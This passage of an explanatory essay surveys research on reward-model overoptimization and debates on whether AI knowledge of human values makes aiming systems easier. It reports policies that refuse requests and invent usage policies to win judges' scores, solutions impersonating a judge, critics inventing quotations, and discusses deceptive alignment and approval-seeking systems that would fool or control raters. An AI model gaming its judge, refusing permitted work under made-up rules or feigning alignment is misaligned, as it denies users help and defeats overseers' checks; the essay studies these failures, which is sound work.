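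Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating from their results. They tried only two policy sizes, and the curves may not hold for models strong enough to manipulate a proxy, which theirs were not. The gold reward also doesn't measure any difference between what the gold model prefers and what people want. For example, the answer to the riddle selected from 30,000 draws was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it higher than the sponge answer.

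### More comparisons allow more search

Training data also affects precision. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't. They found no simple formula for the effect of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If designers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of K nats, the largest gain in true reward they can achieve is roughly proportional to

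√min(log M, K).

The proof treats the true reward of each response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others, so the best the designers can do is find the best of those 2M. On average, this gains them at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2M)). If only a fraction p of all responses suits a given prompt, 2pM replaces 2M. Also, no policy within K nats of its starting point can gain more than σ√(2K). The smaller of these two bounds limits the achievable gain.

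To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws to 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward achieved, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Because log M did almost as well, the evidence for the square root is weak for this proxy, but it is stronger for the larger ones. The formula also fitted well when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

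In the theory, designers should let the KL divergence K grow roughly as log(pM). Raising the safe KL divergence from 5 to 10 nats then takes e^5, or about 150, times as many comparisons, but increases the achievable gain only by a factor of √2, or 41%. For best-of-n, the same step means going from about 400 draws to about 60,000, so the number of comparisons has to grow in proportion to the number of draws. The requirement may also be much higher. The construction that Aouad and colleagues use to show that the gain is achievable replaces log(pM) with log(p√(2M)), so the same step would take about 22,000 times as many comparisons.

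The proof also assumes that the proxy knows nothing except the results of the comparisons, which isn't true of a pretrained model. The slow growth still appeared in pretrained models, tested on prompts they hadn't seen. But the experiment measured how the best gain grew with M, and didn't directly test the rule for choosing K. Its largest search reached only about 8 nats, and Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy. They increased M by adding prompts, so the larger datasets were also more varied.

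### Scaling the policy and the judge together

Making only the judge or only the policy larger doesn't show what will happen as AI improves, because both are likely to become more capable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes them grow together by using the same network for both. It trains the policy directly on comparisons between responses, without a separate reward model, making preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. The change in a response's log-probability, multiplied by a constant, serves as an implicit reward.

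*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two similar methods on models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The models summarized Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged how often their summaries beat reference ones. Quality again rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, and the reinforcement learning curve from 2022 fitted the results well. When the researchers allowed a lot of divergence, quality often peaked after the first quarter of the training data.

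The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest was much less prone to it. Smaller models also relied more on length as a sign of quality. This is encouraging for optimists, since making the network larger improved its ability both to judge and to write, and the net effect was good. It is less encouraging that, among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy at predicting preferences was almost unrelated to the quality of the summaries.

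In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) varied the sizes of the judge and the policy separately. The judges were language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that read two stories and chose the better one, and the policies had 0.6 to 8 billion. Some judges gave only a verdict, and others reasoned in writing first. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and verdict-only judges, the best gold rating rose from 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. A larger judge can therefore improve results even when the current one is already as large as the policy.

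Larger policies also did better with verdict-only judges. With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the two smallest policies were still near their best when training ended, after about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320. The largest policy, with 8 billion parameters, reached the highest peak but began to decline first, around step 130. This differs from the 2022 result, although Raychev and colleagues measured optimization in training steps and Gao's team measured it in KL divergence. Still, it suggests that a larger policy can sometimes be quicker to exploit a judge.

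The judges' accuracy before policy training was a poor predictor of how good a policy they would produce. Reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on pairs of human-written stories, but verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge had also learned by different methods, so reasoning itself may not have caused the difference. When the researchers trained policies with copies of one reasoning judge saved at different stages, a copy that was 79.2% accurate produced a better policy than a later copy that was 82.3% accurate. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons are equally robust. These results suggest that a judge can become more accurate on ordinary examples while becoming less reliable on the outputs that optimization produces.

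The gold judge in this experiment isn't fully reliable either. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only run had the same opening line. A different judge compared stories from models trained with the two kinds of judge and chose the verdict-only story in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

School mathematics problems have known answers, so experiments that use them don't need a gold judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to produce solutions that a judge would accept. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. Wang set the standard for acceptance separately for each pairing of policy and judge, so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct solutions. The table shows how many wrong solutions three judges from the same model family accepted before training and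 during steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted, 0.5B policy | Wrong solutions accepted, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45%, rising to 99% | 56%, rising to 98% |
| 3B | 27%, rising to 86% | 36%, rising to 78% |
| 7B | 16%, rising to 47% | 22%, rising to 54% |

The larger judges were much harder to fool, but even the best one came to accept about half of the wrong solutions. Some of its mistakes were simple, such as accepting a fluent solution whose last line added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Across 12 pairings, including some with judges from other families, no policy's accuracy on new problems rose by more than about 4 percentage points. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy improved by 5.4 points, so the judge seems to have prevented that policy's progress. The smaller policy showed no clear improvement with either reward.

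The table also shows that judges accepted a smaller share of wrong solutions when both models grew. The share fell from 86% with the smaller policy and the 3B judge to 54% with the larger policy and the 7B judge, even though the judge's relative size advantage shrank. This suggests that a judge's own quality matters more than its lead over the policy. Over all 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones accepted a smaller share of wrong solutions (a rank correlation of −0.69). But Wang cautions that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations, and both policies were very small.

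*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. The same judge, GPT-4o-mini, checked every answer against a list of criteria. A separate reference panel preferred the larger policies' answers. But as training went on, the panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited, and that share grew at a similar rate for all three policies.

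Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found the manipulation that had been missing in 2022. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b. A policy trained with a 14-billion-parameter verdict-only judge overoptimized in the familiar way, but an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with a small reasoning judge got very high gold scores. When the researchers read its answers, they found that it refused requests, invented a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and called its own refusal appropriate. This strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's creative writing to that of a stronger model about 90% of the time.

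This shows that a fairly weak policy can learn to fool much larger judges, including judges it never trained against. It also makes the earlier curves harder to interpret. If the gold judge shares the proxy's weaknesses, the gold reward can keep rising while the answers become useless, so an experiment may detect no overoptimization even when there is a lot.

### Sudden drops when agents act

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied agents that act on their surroundings rather than only produce text. They trained the agents in four simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, kept each one fixed, and made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their networks. Because neither the proxies nor the agents had any model of what people want, the experiment isolates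 the effect of greater capability without better understanding.

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it dropped suddenly. In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge their cars smoothly onto a highway. Networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept the highway traffic moving fast but left the people in those cars stuck. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of this change.

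The kind of flaw in the proxy seems to have mattered. Four of the nine proxies included everything in the true objective but gave something too little weight, and the true reward fell as the networks grew for only one of these. The other five used a different measure or covered only part of the setting, and the true reward fell for four of them. This resembles the hospital example, in which giving cleaning too little weight did much less damage than leaving it out. But nine cases are too few to establish the pattern, and one of the apparently harmless proxies reduced the true reward when the agent trained for longer.

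The proxy and the true reward were usually strongly correlated, even for agents that ended up with a low true reward. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. Each detector they report did little better than chance on at least one task.

Language models could probably have predicted that drivers would hate being stuck on the ramp, so a proxy built from one might have avoided this failure. But the judges in the language-model experiments score finished text that contains everything they need, whereas a judge of an agent's actions also has to predict their consequences. A reward model's accuracy on chat answers is therefore weak evidence that it can predict what people would value in open-ended action.

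### Why the exponents can't be combined

We can't yet calculate whether value knowledge grows fast enough to offset stronger optimization. Takemoto's exponent for how quickly larger models approach people's moral judgements describes choices about traffic accidents, while β in the overoptimization curves describes how badly a reward model misjudges the outputs that a search selects. Nobody has measured how one depends on the other. The relationship needn't even have a consistent direction, since the reasoning judges became less useful in training as their accuracy rose.

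In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) models the effort needed to keep a risk below a fixed level as aN^α, where N measures a model's capability. If the available effort grows in proportion to N, scaling helps when α is below 1 and makes matters worse when it is above 1. Canale argues that each value of α is specific to a particular risk, training method and evaluation. The estimate is 0.60 for making a set of small classifiers resistant to adversarial attacks. For language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the estimates are −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated dispositions. The result for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is too uncertain to show whether scaling helps.

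Averaging such exponents would be misleading, because Canale proves that the total effort eventually grows at the rate of the largest one. For example, if a risk with an exponent of 0.5 now takes a hundred times as much effort to control as a risk with an exponent of 1.2, the second will take more effort than the first once N has grown about 720-fold. Good results on most risks would therefore provide little reassurance if the effort needed to prevent one serious kind of reward hacking grew faster than capability.

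## The reply that aiming the system is the bottleneck

Many people who worry about strong optimizers accept that language models know a lot about human values and will soon know more. They reply that the main difficulty was always going to be pointing, which means making a system's choices depend on one particular thing it represents and not on a close substitute. The news site that perfectly predicted what readers would find worth reading, but ranked articles by how long people stayed, had a pointing problem. If pointing is the bottleneck, a strong optimizer could keep learning about human values without becoming any safer.

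In 2023, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued about this at length with several people from MIRI.

### What Barnett claimed

Barnett thought that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic because it showed progress on value identification, the job of producing a function that outsiders can use to rate outcomes. GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant, even when their wording was slightly off. Anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good. Barnett expected later models to supply a value function about as reliable as an average person's judgement, which designers could then give to an optimizer. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about people, and he agreed that MIRI had never expected advanced AI to be ignorant of human values.

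He also argued that MIRI had once considered this hard. The MIRI researcher Nate Soares wrote in *The Value Learning Problem* that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy. In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He blamed the flood first on an objective that left out other things Mickey cares about. He then described two jobs for researchers: designing a process that learns the right objective, and making sure that the system's search serves that objective. According to Barnett, language models have made it much easier to learn the objective, but making the search serve it may be as hard as ever.

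Barnett seems right that MIRI treated the learning job as unsolved. But Soares replied that picking something worth optimizing for is less than 20% of the alignment problem, and that most of the rest is the difficulty of pointing an AI at anything at all. So even if language models had finished the job Barnett was talking about, Soares would have become only a little more hopeful.

Barnett expected the objection that a superintelligence needs a better value function than an average person could supply. He answered that *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is about the wisher's own judgements, not those of an ideal moralist. This reading is fair, since the son would recognise the exploding gas main as a disaster at once. However, a function that is as good as a human at answering ordinary questions may not do as well when an optimizer chooses the questions.

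### Why wanting may be harder to instil than knowing

Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He distinguishes getting something into an AI's predictions from getting it into its preferences, and says MIRI was always talking about preferences. In his view, instilling any preference is unreliable, and the complexity of human values makes the problem worse because there is more to get right. He compares better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine would need good bearings, but friction in the bearings isn't what stops people from building one.

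Complexity could multiply the difficulty. If developers had to instil 50 values one at a time, and each attempt worked 90% of the time, they would get all 50 right only 0.5% of the time. This calculation assumes that the values have to be instilled separately, which Barnett's supporters doubt because a language model has already learned them together.

A defender of Yudkowsky's position explained why training should correct an AI's beliefs more readily than its preferences. Reality "bites back" against false beliefs, because a flaw in an AI's reasoning tends to spoil its predictions in many fields at once, so anything that trains it to predict well will tend to remove the flaw. But an AI that doesn't value human welfare needn't be any worse at chemistry. Developers who want an accurate model of the economy can therefore give an AI data and good habits of reasoning and let it work out the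 details, but this won't make it want the economy to be in any particular state.

The same defender imagined developers who want an AI to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe. Suppose the AI ends up wanting to calculate digits of pi instead, and believes that making diamonds for now is the best way to get there, perhaps because its developers would otherwise change it. It will behave just like an AI that wants diamonds, so training won't favor either one. If the developers half succeed and the AI comes to like carbon atoms, nothing will make it go on to want diamonds. Skills are different, because an AI that learns half of what it needs to solve hard problems will usually find the other half useful.

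Critics answered that in machine learning, the training signal corrects the system, and developers choose that signal. Developers could make half of all training examples about acting well, and the system would then be penalized as much for a bad choice as for a false belief. The critics also rejected the claim that half-learned values stay half-learned. A system might learn never to lie without learning that one may lie to Nazis hunting for somebody. It would then get those cases wrong, and training would correct it. Training improves skills in the same way, as when a simulated robot first learns to stumble forward and then to walk properly.

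This is a good answer as long as the corrections are accurate. But a wrong prediction about tomorrow's weather will fail tomorrow whether or not anybody understands why, whereas training penalizes a wrong preference only if a rater or a written check detects its effects. The diamond example is designed so that nobody can notice them. Training can also never correct a mistake that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to make the correction.

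### What survives a strong search

Soares's own reply focused more on what GPT-4 had shown it could do than on preferences. Suppose Alice is in labour and the car that should take her to hospital has a flat tyre. GPT-4 knows that someone should call an ambulance, but according to Soares, the hard part of specifying values was always finding concepts that are still good after a powerful optimizer has pushed them as far as they will go. He doesn't think answers to ethical dilemmas contain that information, however sensible they are. Given enough time, a civilization of careful people might work out how to make a wonderful future, but they would do it by learning and arguing, and would end up with a great deal that wasn't in any of their first answers.

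Barnett asked whether ordinary people can single out concepts like these. If they can't, the standard looks unreasonable to him, and if they can, he saw no reason why language models wouldn't soon do it too. Soares answered that people can't do it directly, but that sufficiently careful people can do it indirectly. They would define the goal as whatever people would conclude under suitable conditions, as in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, instead of describing a good future themselves. He thinks this is probably the right approach to the immense task of describing goodness to a computer, which is the problem most people see first.

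When a goal is defined indirectly, as whatever someone would conclude, it matters a great deal whose conclusions it refers to. Soares expects much worse results from a superintelligence aimed at what a language model's version of a person would conclude than from one aimed at what a careful person would conclude, because small errors in that version compound during long reflection. As an invented example, if the model's version reasons as the person would at 99% of steps and never recovers from an error, it has only a 37% chance of still agreeing with the person after 100 steps. This objection applies to the AI's knowledge of values as well as its motivation. Better understanding could answer it, because at 99.99% per step the chance would be 99%.

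When Barnett asked for something humans can do that models wouldn't be able to do by 2028, Soares proposed training a model only on text written up to 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect it to come up with coherent extrapolated volition or a similar idea. He admitted that this would test the relevant ability only tangentially, since thinking of indirection is very different from knowing what people would conclude. It is unclear what evidence from present models would change Soares's mind, and Barnett has kept pressing the point. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for critics to answer, and respond instead to Yudkowsky and Soares as its leading voices.

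### How short the pointer can be

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* says that a finite message could describe every judgement a person would make, but that the message would be long. In the earlier example based on the theorem of Marklund and colleagues, a safe proxy needed about 4 million bits. Yudkowsky's expectation that designers will fail would make sense if they had to instil all of that precisely.

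A participant in the 2023 exchange suggested that language models reduce the information a program needs to specify what is good. Once a model contains the concept of goodness, a program can refer to it with an instruction such as "ask the model what is good", which takes about 200 bits in ordinary text encoding. The millions of other bits needed to describe the concept are already in the model, and nobody had to write them down for this purpose.

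Bensinger replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also very short. A random stranger will know right from wrong about as well as the average person, but nobody thinks that phoning one solves alignment, and phoning a moral philosopher wouldn't solve it either. He argued that a short message isn't enough, and that anyone who finds GPT-4 reassuring should explain how its answers would help people control something much more powerful.

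Phoning a stranger for advice fails partly for reasons that don't apply to a model's own concepts. The stranger is slower than the system she is advising, doesn't know the situation, and couldn't understand it even if somebody explained it. An adviser that is part of the system can use the system's own representation of the situation and advise on every step of a plan. One defender of Barnett compared this to calling someone who is as clever as you and plugged directly into your brain.

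This disposes of the analogy, but I think Bensinger's demand for an explanation stands, or at any rate the defender's comparison doesn't meet it.

 

The con artist's understanding of the widow is also fast, well informed and inside his own head, but it doesn't protect her. Something has to make the system's choices depend on the concept. If designers do this by having the system maximize the model's answers, those answers become a proxy like any other. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the policy fooled GPT-4.1, which surely had the concept of a good answer. A concept can include everything that matters and still fail under a strong search. For example, a network that has learned every feature of a face may still give its highest score to an image that isn't a face.

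Another participant argued that the length of the pointer is the wrong thing to measure. What matters is how complex a goal is given the system's world model, its general picture of how things work, and how that compares with the complexity of other goals that would do equally well in training. Write K(G | W) for the length in bits of the shortest description of a goal G that uses the world model W. Suppose, as a simplification, that training favours simple goals and that each extra bit halves a goal's chances. Then

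(chance of G₁) / (chance of G₂) = 2^(K(G₂ | W) − K(G₁ | W)).

Suppose that "what is good" takes 40 bits to specify and "what raters approve of" takes 35. Training is then 32 times as likely to produce a system that pursues approval as one that pursues what is good. If a better world model takes 20 bits off each description, both goals become much easier to specify, but the odds stay the same. Better understanding helps only if it shortens the description of what is good more than the description of what raters approve of. If it took 25 bits off the first and 15 off the second, the odds would reverse.

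The number of alternatives matters too. A system with almost any long-term goal may have a reason to behave well during training, so that it can pursue that goal later. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. If a million such goals each take 40 bits to specify, together they are about 30 times as likely as one good goal that takes 25 bits, even though the good goal is far simpler than any of them.

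Nobody has measured the lengths of these pointers in a real network, and it isn't clear that training favours simple goals in quite this way, so the argument can't show that training will produce the wrong goal. But a short pointer to the right goal is weak evidence on its own that training will produce that goal, because a better world model also shortens the pointers to wrong goals. For example, "Ask the model what the head of the company thinks is good" is only a few words longer than the pointer to the right goal.

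### A rival target

The alternative goal that worries people most is human approval, because developers reward it directly. Raters usually prefer the better answer, so the training data are equally consistent with the goals of doing what is good and doing what raters approve of.

A weak model might not clearly represent either what is good or what raters will approve of, but a capable one will represent both. It has read about exams, job interviews and people who behave well only when watched, so it can tell the two apart. As it learns more, it gets better at predicting both what is good and where raters will go wrong, but that knowledge doesn't by itself favour either as a goal.

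When the goal of pleasing raters and the goal of doing good predict different marks, the training data favour pleasing raters. If a rater predictably marks a bad answer as good, the goal of pleasing raters predicts her mark and the goal of doing good doesn't. Careless slips don't matter much, because neither goal predicts them. Suppose a learner weighs the two goals by how well they predict the marks and assumes that 5% of marks are random slips. Each mark that follows a predictable error then multiplies the odds in favour of pleasing raters by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Ten such marks in a whole training run multiply the odds by a factor of about six trillion, or 42 bits, which would outweigh even a 40-bit advantage in simplicity for doing good.

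Asking the raters doesn't help either. Soares recalled an old thought experiment of Yudkowsky's in which an AI tests whether its objective is what people value or what they give a thumbs-up. It builds something that looks good to people but isn't, and shows it to them. They give it a thumbs-up, so the AI concludes that its objective is the thumbs-up.

The two goals can look the same until the search gets stronger. Suppose an engineering office trains a system to write maintenance plans for bridges, and an engineer checks each plan for an hour before approving or rejecting it. Of the plans the system might draft, 10% are sound. One in 100,000 has a dangerous fault that she can't find in an hour, and looks slightly better to her than any sound plan because it costs less. She would reject all the others. Suppose also that the system can always tell which plans are dangerous, so its value knowledge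 is perfect.

In training, the system considers 100 drafts for each bridge. If it aims at safe bridges, it will practically always submit a sound plan, but if it aims at the engineer's approval, it will submit a dangerous one for about one bridge in a thousand. After a few hundred bridges, the office has most likely seen no difference between the two. Later, with more computing power, the system considers a million drafts for each bridge. The version that aims at safety still submits sound plans, while the version that aims at approval submits a dangerous one nearly every time.

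Better understanding of people can also make things worse even if the number of drafts stays the same. Suppose the system learns that the engineer never checks suppliers' certificates, and starts to design plans around that. If one draft in 100 now has a fault she will miss, a search of only 100 drafts has a 63% chance of finding at least one. The version that aims at safety might use the same insight to attach a note telling her which certificates to check.

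Developers can try to separate the goals by having someone check a sample of plans far more thoroughly. If an inspector spends a week on each plan and catches the dangerous ones, the marks no longer favour the goal of pleasing a hurried engineer. The marks are still consistent with the goal of pleasing the inspector, but that goal is closer to what the office wants, because a week's inspection misses fewer faults than a hurried check.

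A more optimistic reply is that a language model isn't impartial between goals, because its training text contains many people who try to do good work and few who care only about a rater's mark. When developers reward helpful answers, the easiest change may be to make the model play somebody helpful. If so, the model starts out much less likely to seek approval than to try to help, and a modest number of mistaken marks may not be enough to reverse that. This is plausible, but it is a claim about what training does to real networks, and the argument from understanding alone doesn't establish it.

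### Whether good conduct carries over

The bridge system behaved well in training and badly later, the pattern *A central AI alignment problem* warns about. Planning works in much the same way everywhere, but an AI's good conduct may depend on features of its training that new settings lack. If confusion about what supervisors want isn't the main obstacle, as *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* holds, a better understanding of what they want wouldn't help much.

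The best answer depends on what produces the good conduct. For example, two cooks may have a guest who is allergic to peanuts. One has learned a rule against serving peanuts, while the other wants the guest to stay well. If both read that lupin flour can trigger the same allergy, only the cook who cares about the guest has a reason to stop baking with it. His conduct improves whenever he learns something relevant. Likewise, if an AI's choices depend on its concept of what people would want, its conduct should carry over to new situations about as well as the concept does. That concept is part of the general knowledge that everyone expects to improve. Millidge's view that judging outcomes generalizes further than bringing them about would then count strongly in favour of safety.

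If a well-aimed system's good conduct extends to new situations as its knowledge grows, the developers' task is much easier than the pessimists suggest, because they would have to aim the system well only once and not separately for every new situation. But an approval-seeking system's conduct extends with its knowledge in the same way. Generalization therefore doesn't remove the bottleneck, because it amplifies whatever aim the developers gave the system.

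### Which comes first

The order in which an AI gains abilities affects how hard it is to aim. In the older picture, which Bensinger's 2013 essay assumed, programmers would have to write the AI's goal before it could understand them. Barnett guesses that MIRI expected machines to understand language only just before they reached general intelligence, too late for anyone to use that understanding. Yudkowsky agrees that he and his colleagues didn't expect GPT-4, and says that the path a technology takes is harder to predict than where it ends up.

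Language models learned what people mean well before they could carry out long projects by themselves. Developers can therefore describe a goal in ordinary words, ask the model how it interprets them, and fix misunderstandings while the model is still too weak to do much damage. One of Barnett's defenders said that designers used to have to specify values that the machine would only work out later, when it was too late for them to refer to those values, but can now build the machine from parts that already contain the concepts.

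Bensinger asked for concrete ways this would leave people better placed to handle a superintelligence if one were eight years away. Somebody suggested making systems think in text that people can read. Bensinger agreed that such ideas were worth pursuing and said MIRI had started one, the Visible Thoughts Project, but he denied that this and a few more like it would solve a major part of the problem. Others on MIRI's side added that the rise of deep learning had been bad news overall, because nobody understands how a network's internals produce its answers. A critic objected that developers can read and change every number in a network, which they can't do with a brain. That is true, but reading the numbers doesn't show developers what they mean. To aim a system at a concept, developers need to find the concept and make the system's choices depend on it. Gilg and colleagues came fairly close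 to this for choices between simple tasks by editing Gemma's activations, but the evaluation they found changed with the character Gemma was playing.

People also disagreed somewhat about which concept to aim at. One pessimist said that nobody sensible would put a model's idea of everyday morality in charge of a superintelligence, and that it would be better to instil something like corrigibility or a preference for low impact. The pessimist argued that human writing teaches little about these values because people don't hold them. The reply was that people do write about them, and that corrigibility is largely an elaboration of the familiar idea "keep doing what these people say". Text probably does give a model the rough concept, but it is doubtful that it gives enough detail for the concept to hold up under strong optimization, since there are few examples of anyone living by it.

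Early understanding also has a drawback, because it makes the rival target, pleasing the raters, available from the start. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a young child whose parents punish him for trying to steal a cookie. His brain considers two rules, "never steal" and "don't steal if you'll get caught". Five-year-olds get caught even when they think they won't, so he settles on never stealing, and as an adult he never gets round to reconsidering. Yudkowsky gave what he called a facile answer, that the Soviets also believed in a psychology without innate instincts, tried to use it to raise a new kind of person, and failed. If he is right, children become honest partly because of instincts that an AI wouldn't have.

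Alexander's story suggests that developers should settle an AI's motives while it is still bad at getting away with things. Language models fit the story only in part. By the time developers start to reward a model's behaviour, it has already read about people getting caught and getting away with things, so it knows both rules, as the child did. But a model that often guesses wrong about what raters will miss can't benefit much from the dishonest rule. It does better by giving good answers, so training at that stage favours the honest rule. This advantage shrinks as the model gets better at guessing. Further training could then undo what the early training achieved, unless the model has come to want to keep its motives, as Bostrom's argument about goal-content integrity would predict for a system that plans ahead.

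The timing argument seriously weakens the older version of the reply, in which designers had to aim the machine at a goal it couldn't yet understand. Designers now have a period in which the machine understands them but can't yet outwit them. The argument does much less to weaken the claim that aiming remains the bottleneck, because the machine's understanding gives designers a target but doesn't let them check whether the machine is pursuing it.

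### How exact the aim has to be

If a near miss were always fatal, that period might not be worth much. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith responds to the pessimism of Yudkowsky and Soares on this question. He points out that image models classify pictures in ways that aren't quite human, and that some altered images fool them but wouldn't fool a person. People can still rely on them for many real uses, including with pictures unlike those in the training data. Carlsmith thinks an AI with alien motivations might likewise be reliable enough, especially if people only need it to turn down chances to take power from them, which requires much less than agreeing with them about everything.

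The comparison works better for some errors of aim than for others. If the bridge system favored steel over concrete for no good reason, the town would get safe bridges that cost a little too much. If it aimed at approval, which most people would consider a near miss, it would be safe only while it couldn't fool the engineer. An approval-seeking system would also have a reason to control its raters if it became able to, since they would then approve of anything. So which wrong goal developers give a system may matter more than how close that goal is to the one they intended.

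Image models also have an easier task. They are reliable on ordinary photographs but fail on images that someone has searched for to fool them. A strong optimizer does a similar search whenever it plans, because it looks for the options that rank highest by its own motives. It can therefore find the cases where those motives go wrong without an outside attacker. As with reward models, the amount of error that is tolerable depends on how hard the system searches.

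Carlsmith shares Yudkowsky and Soares's alarm at the idea of having to rely on AIs with alien motivations. He is more optimistic than they are that it could work, but he calls it extremely dangerous to count on smarter-than-human AIs to refuse power when their drives are strange. If people do end up trying it with earlier generations of AI, he thinks a key goal should be to move quickly to some other arrangement.

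## Training methods that try to connect knowledge to choice

Developers who want a model to act on its concept of good conduct can use a model's knowledge of values to determine which behaviour training reinforces. They don't need to locate the concept inside the network first. If this works, the training target should improve as models learn more about people, without anyone having to write a better one. Developers mainly try this by having a model judge outputs during training, or by teaching a model what its values are meant to be before training its behaviour.

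### Letting a model judge

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the model being trained generates several answers to a prompt. A judge, usually a separate model, scores each answer using instructions about what makes an answer good. The training algorithm then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely, and the cycle repeats. A judge with a better understanding of human values should catch more bad answers, so each generation of models could supply a better training target for the next.

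But the policy improves too. A judge that makes fewer mistakes may be no safer if the policy searches widely enough to find the ones that remain. Training then makes the answers that the judge wrongly approves more common, so a mistake that was rare at first can come to dominate the policy's output. The judge and policy may also share blind spots, especially if developers built both from similar data. The policy can then make mistakes that neither it nor the judge recognises, even without searching for flaws in the judge.

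In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics against a smaller, fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They used the known answers only to check its results. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems, and the policy started slightly below that but soon overtook it. The policy's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, and the judge's verdicts became increasingly unreliable. A separate policy rewarded for correct answers peaked at 77.3%.

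The policy had learned to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words, the policy exploited it sooner.

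They also tried to put the policy's own knowledge at the judge's disposal. In their debate method, the same model also plays a critic, which attacks each solution and earns reward when the judge rejects it. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up. This is a real success for the idea of using a model's knowledge to improve its own target, but it took some engineering. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because it earned reward only for rejections. (Training overrode instructions in the other direction as well, since policies told to give wrong answers soon went back to solving the problems.)

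In a further test, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with the true answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately, but made slow progress when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. A system may therefore contain knowledge that never affects the reward. All of these results come from tests of behaviour at one policy size, and the researchers expect judges to have more trouble spotting persuasive but unsound arguments about values than about mathematics.

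Larger judges are harder to fool within a model family, but size doesn't reliably predict this across families. In Wang's experiments with the smaller policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge came to accept 76% of wrong solutions and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge accepted 89%, compared with 47% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge. A large size advantage over the policy didn't guarantee safety either. A judge about six times the size of its policy reached the halfway mark for being fooled 3.5 times sooner than a judge about five times the size of its policy.

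### What a policy learns from its judge

Training with even an accurate grader gives a model less knowledge than one might hope. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". Across 814 training runs, they varied the grader and tested the models on new questions.

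Before training, Llama named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire in all 32 tries. After 120 training steps with a strict judge, it answered "I don't know". It refused to name 98% of the 187 capitals of former states that it could name before training, including those of Yugoslavia and Austria-Hungary, but still answered for present-day countries.

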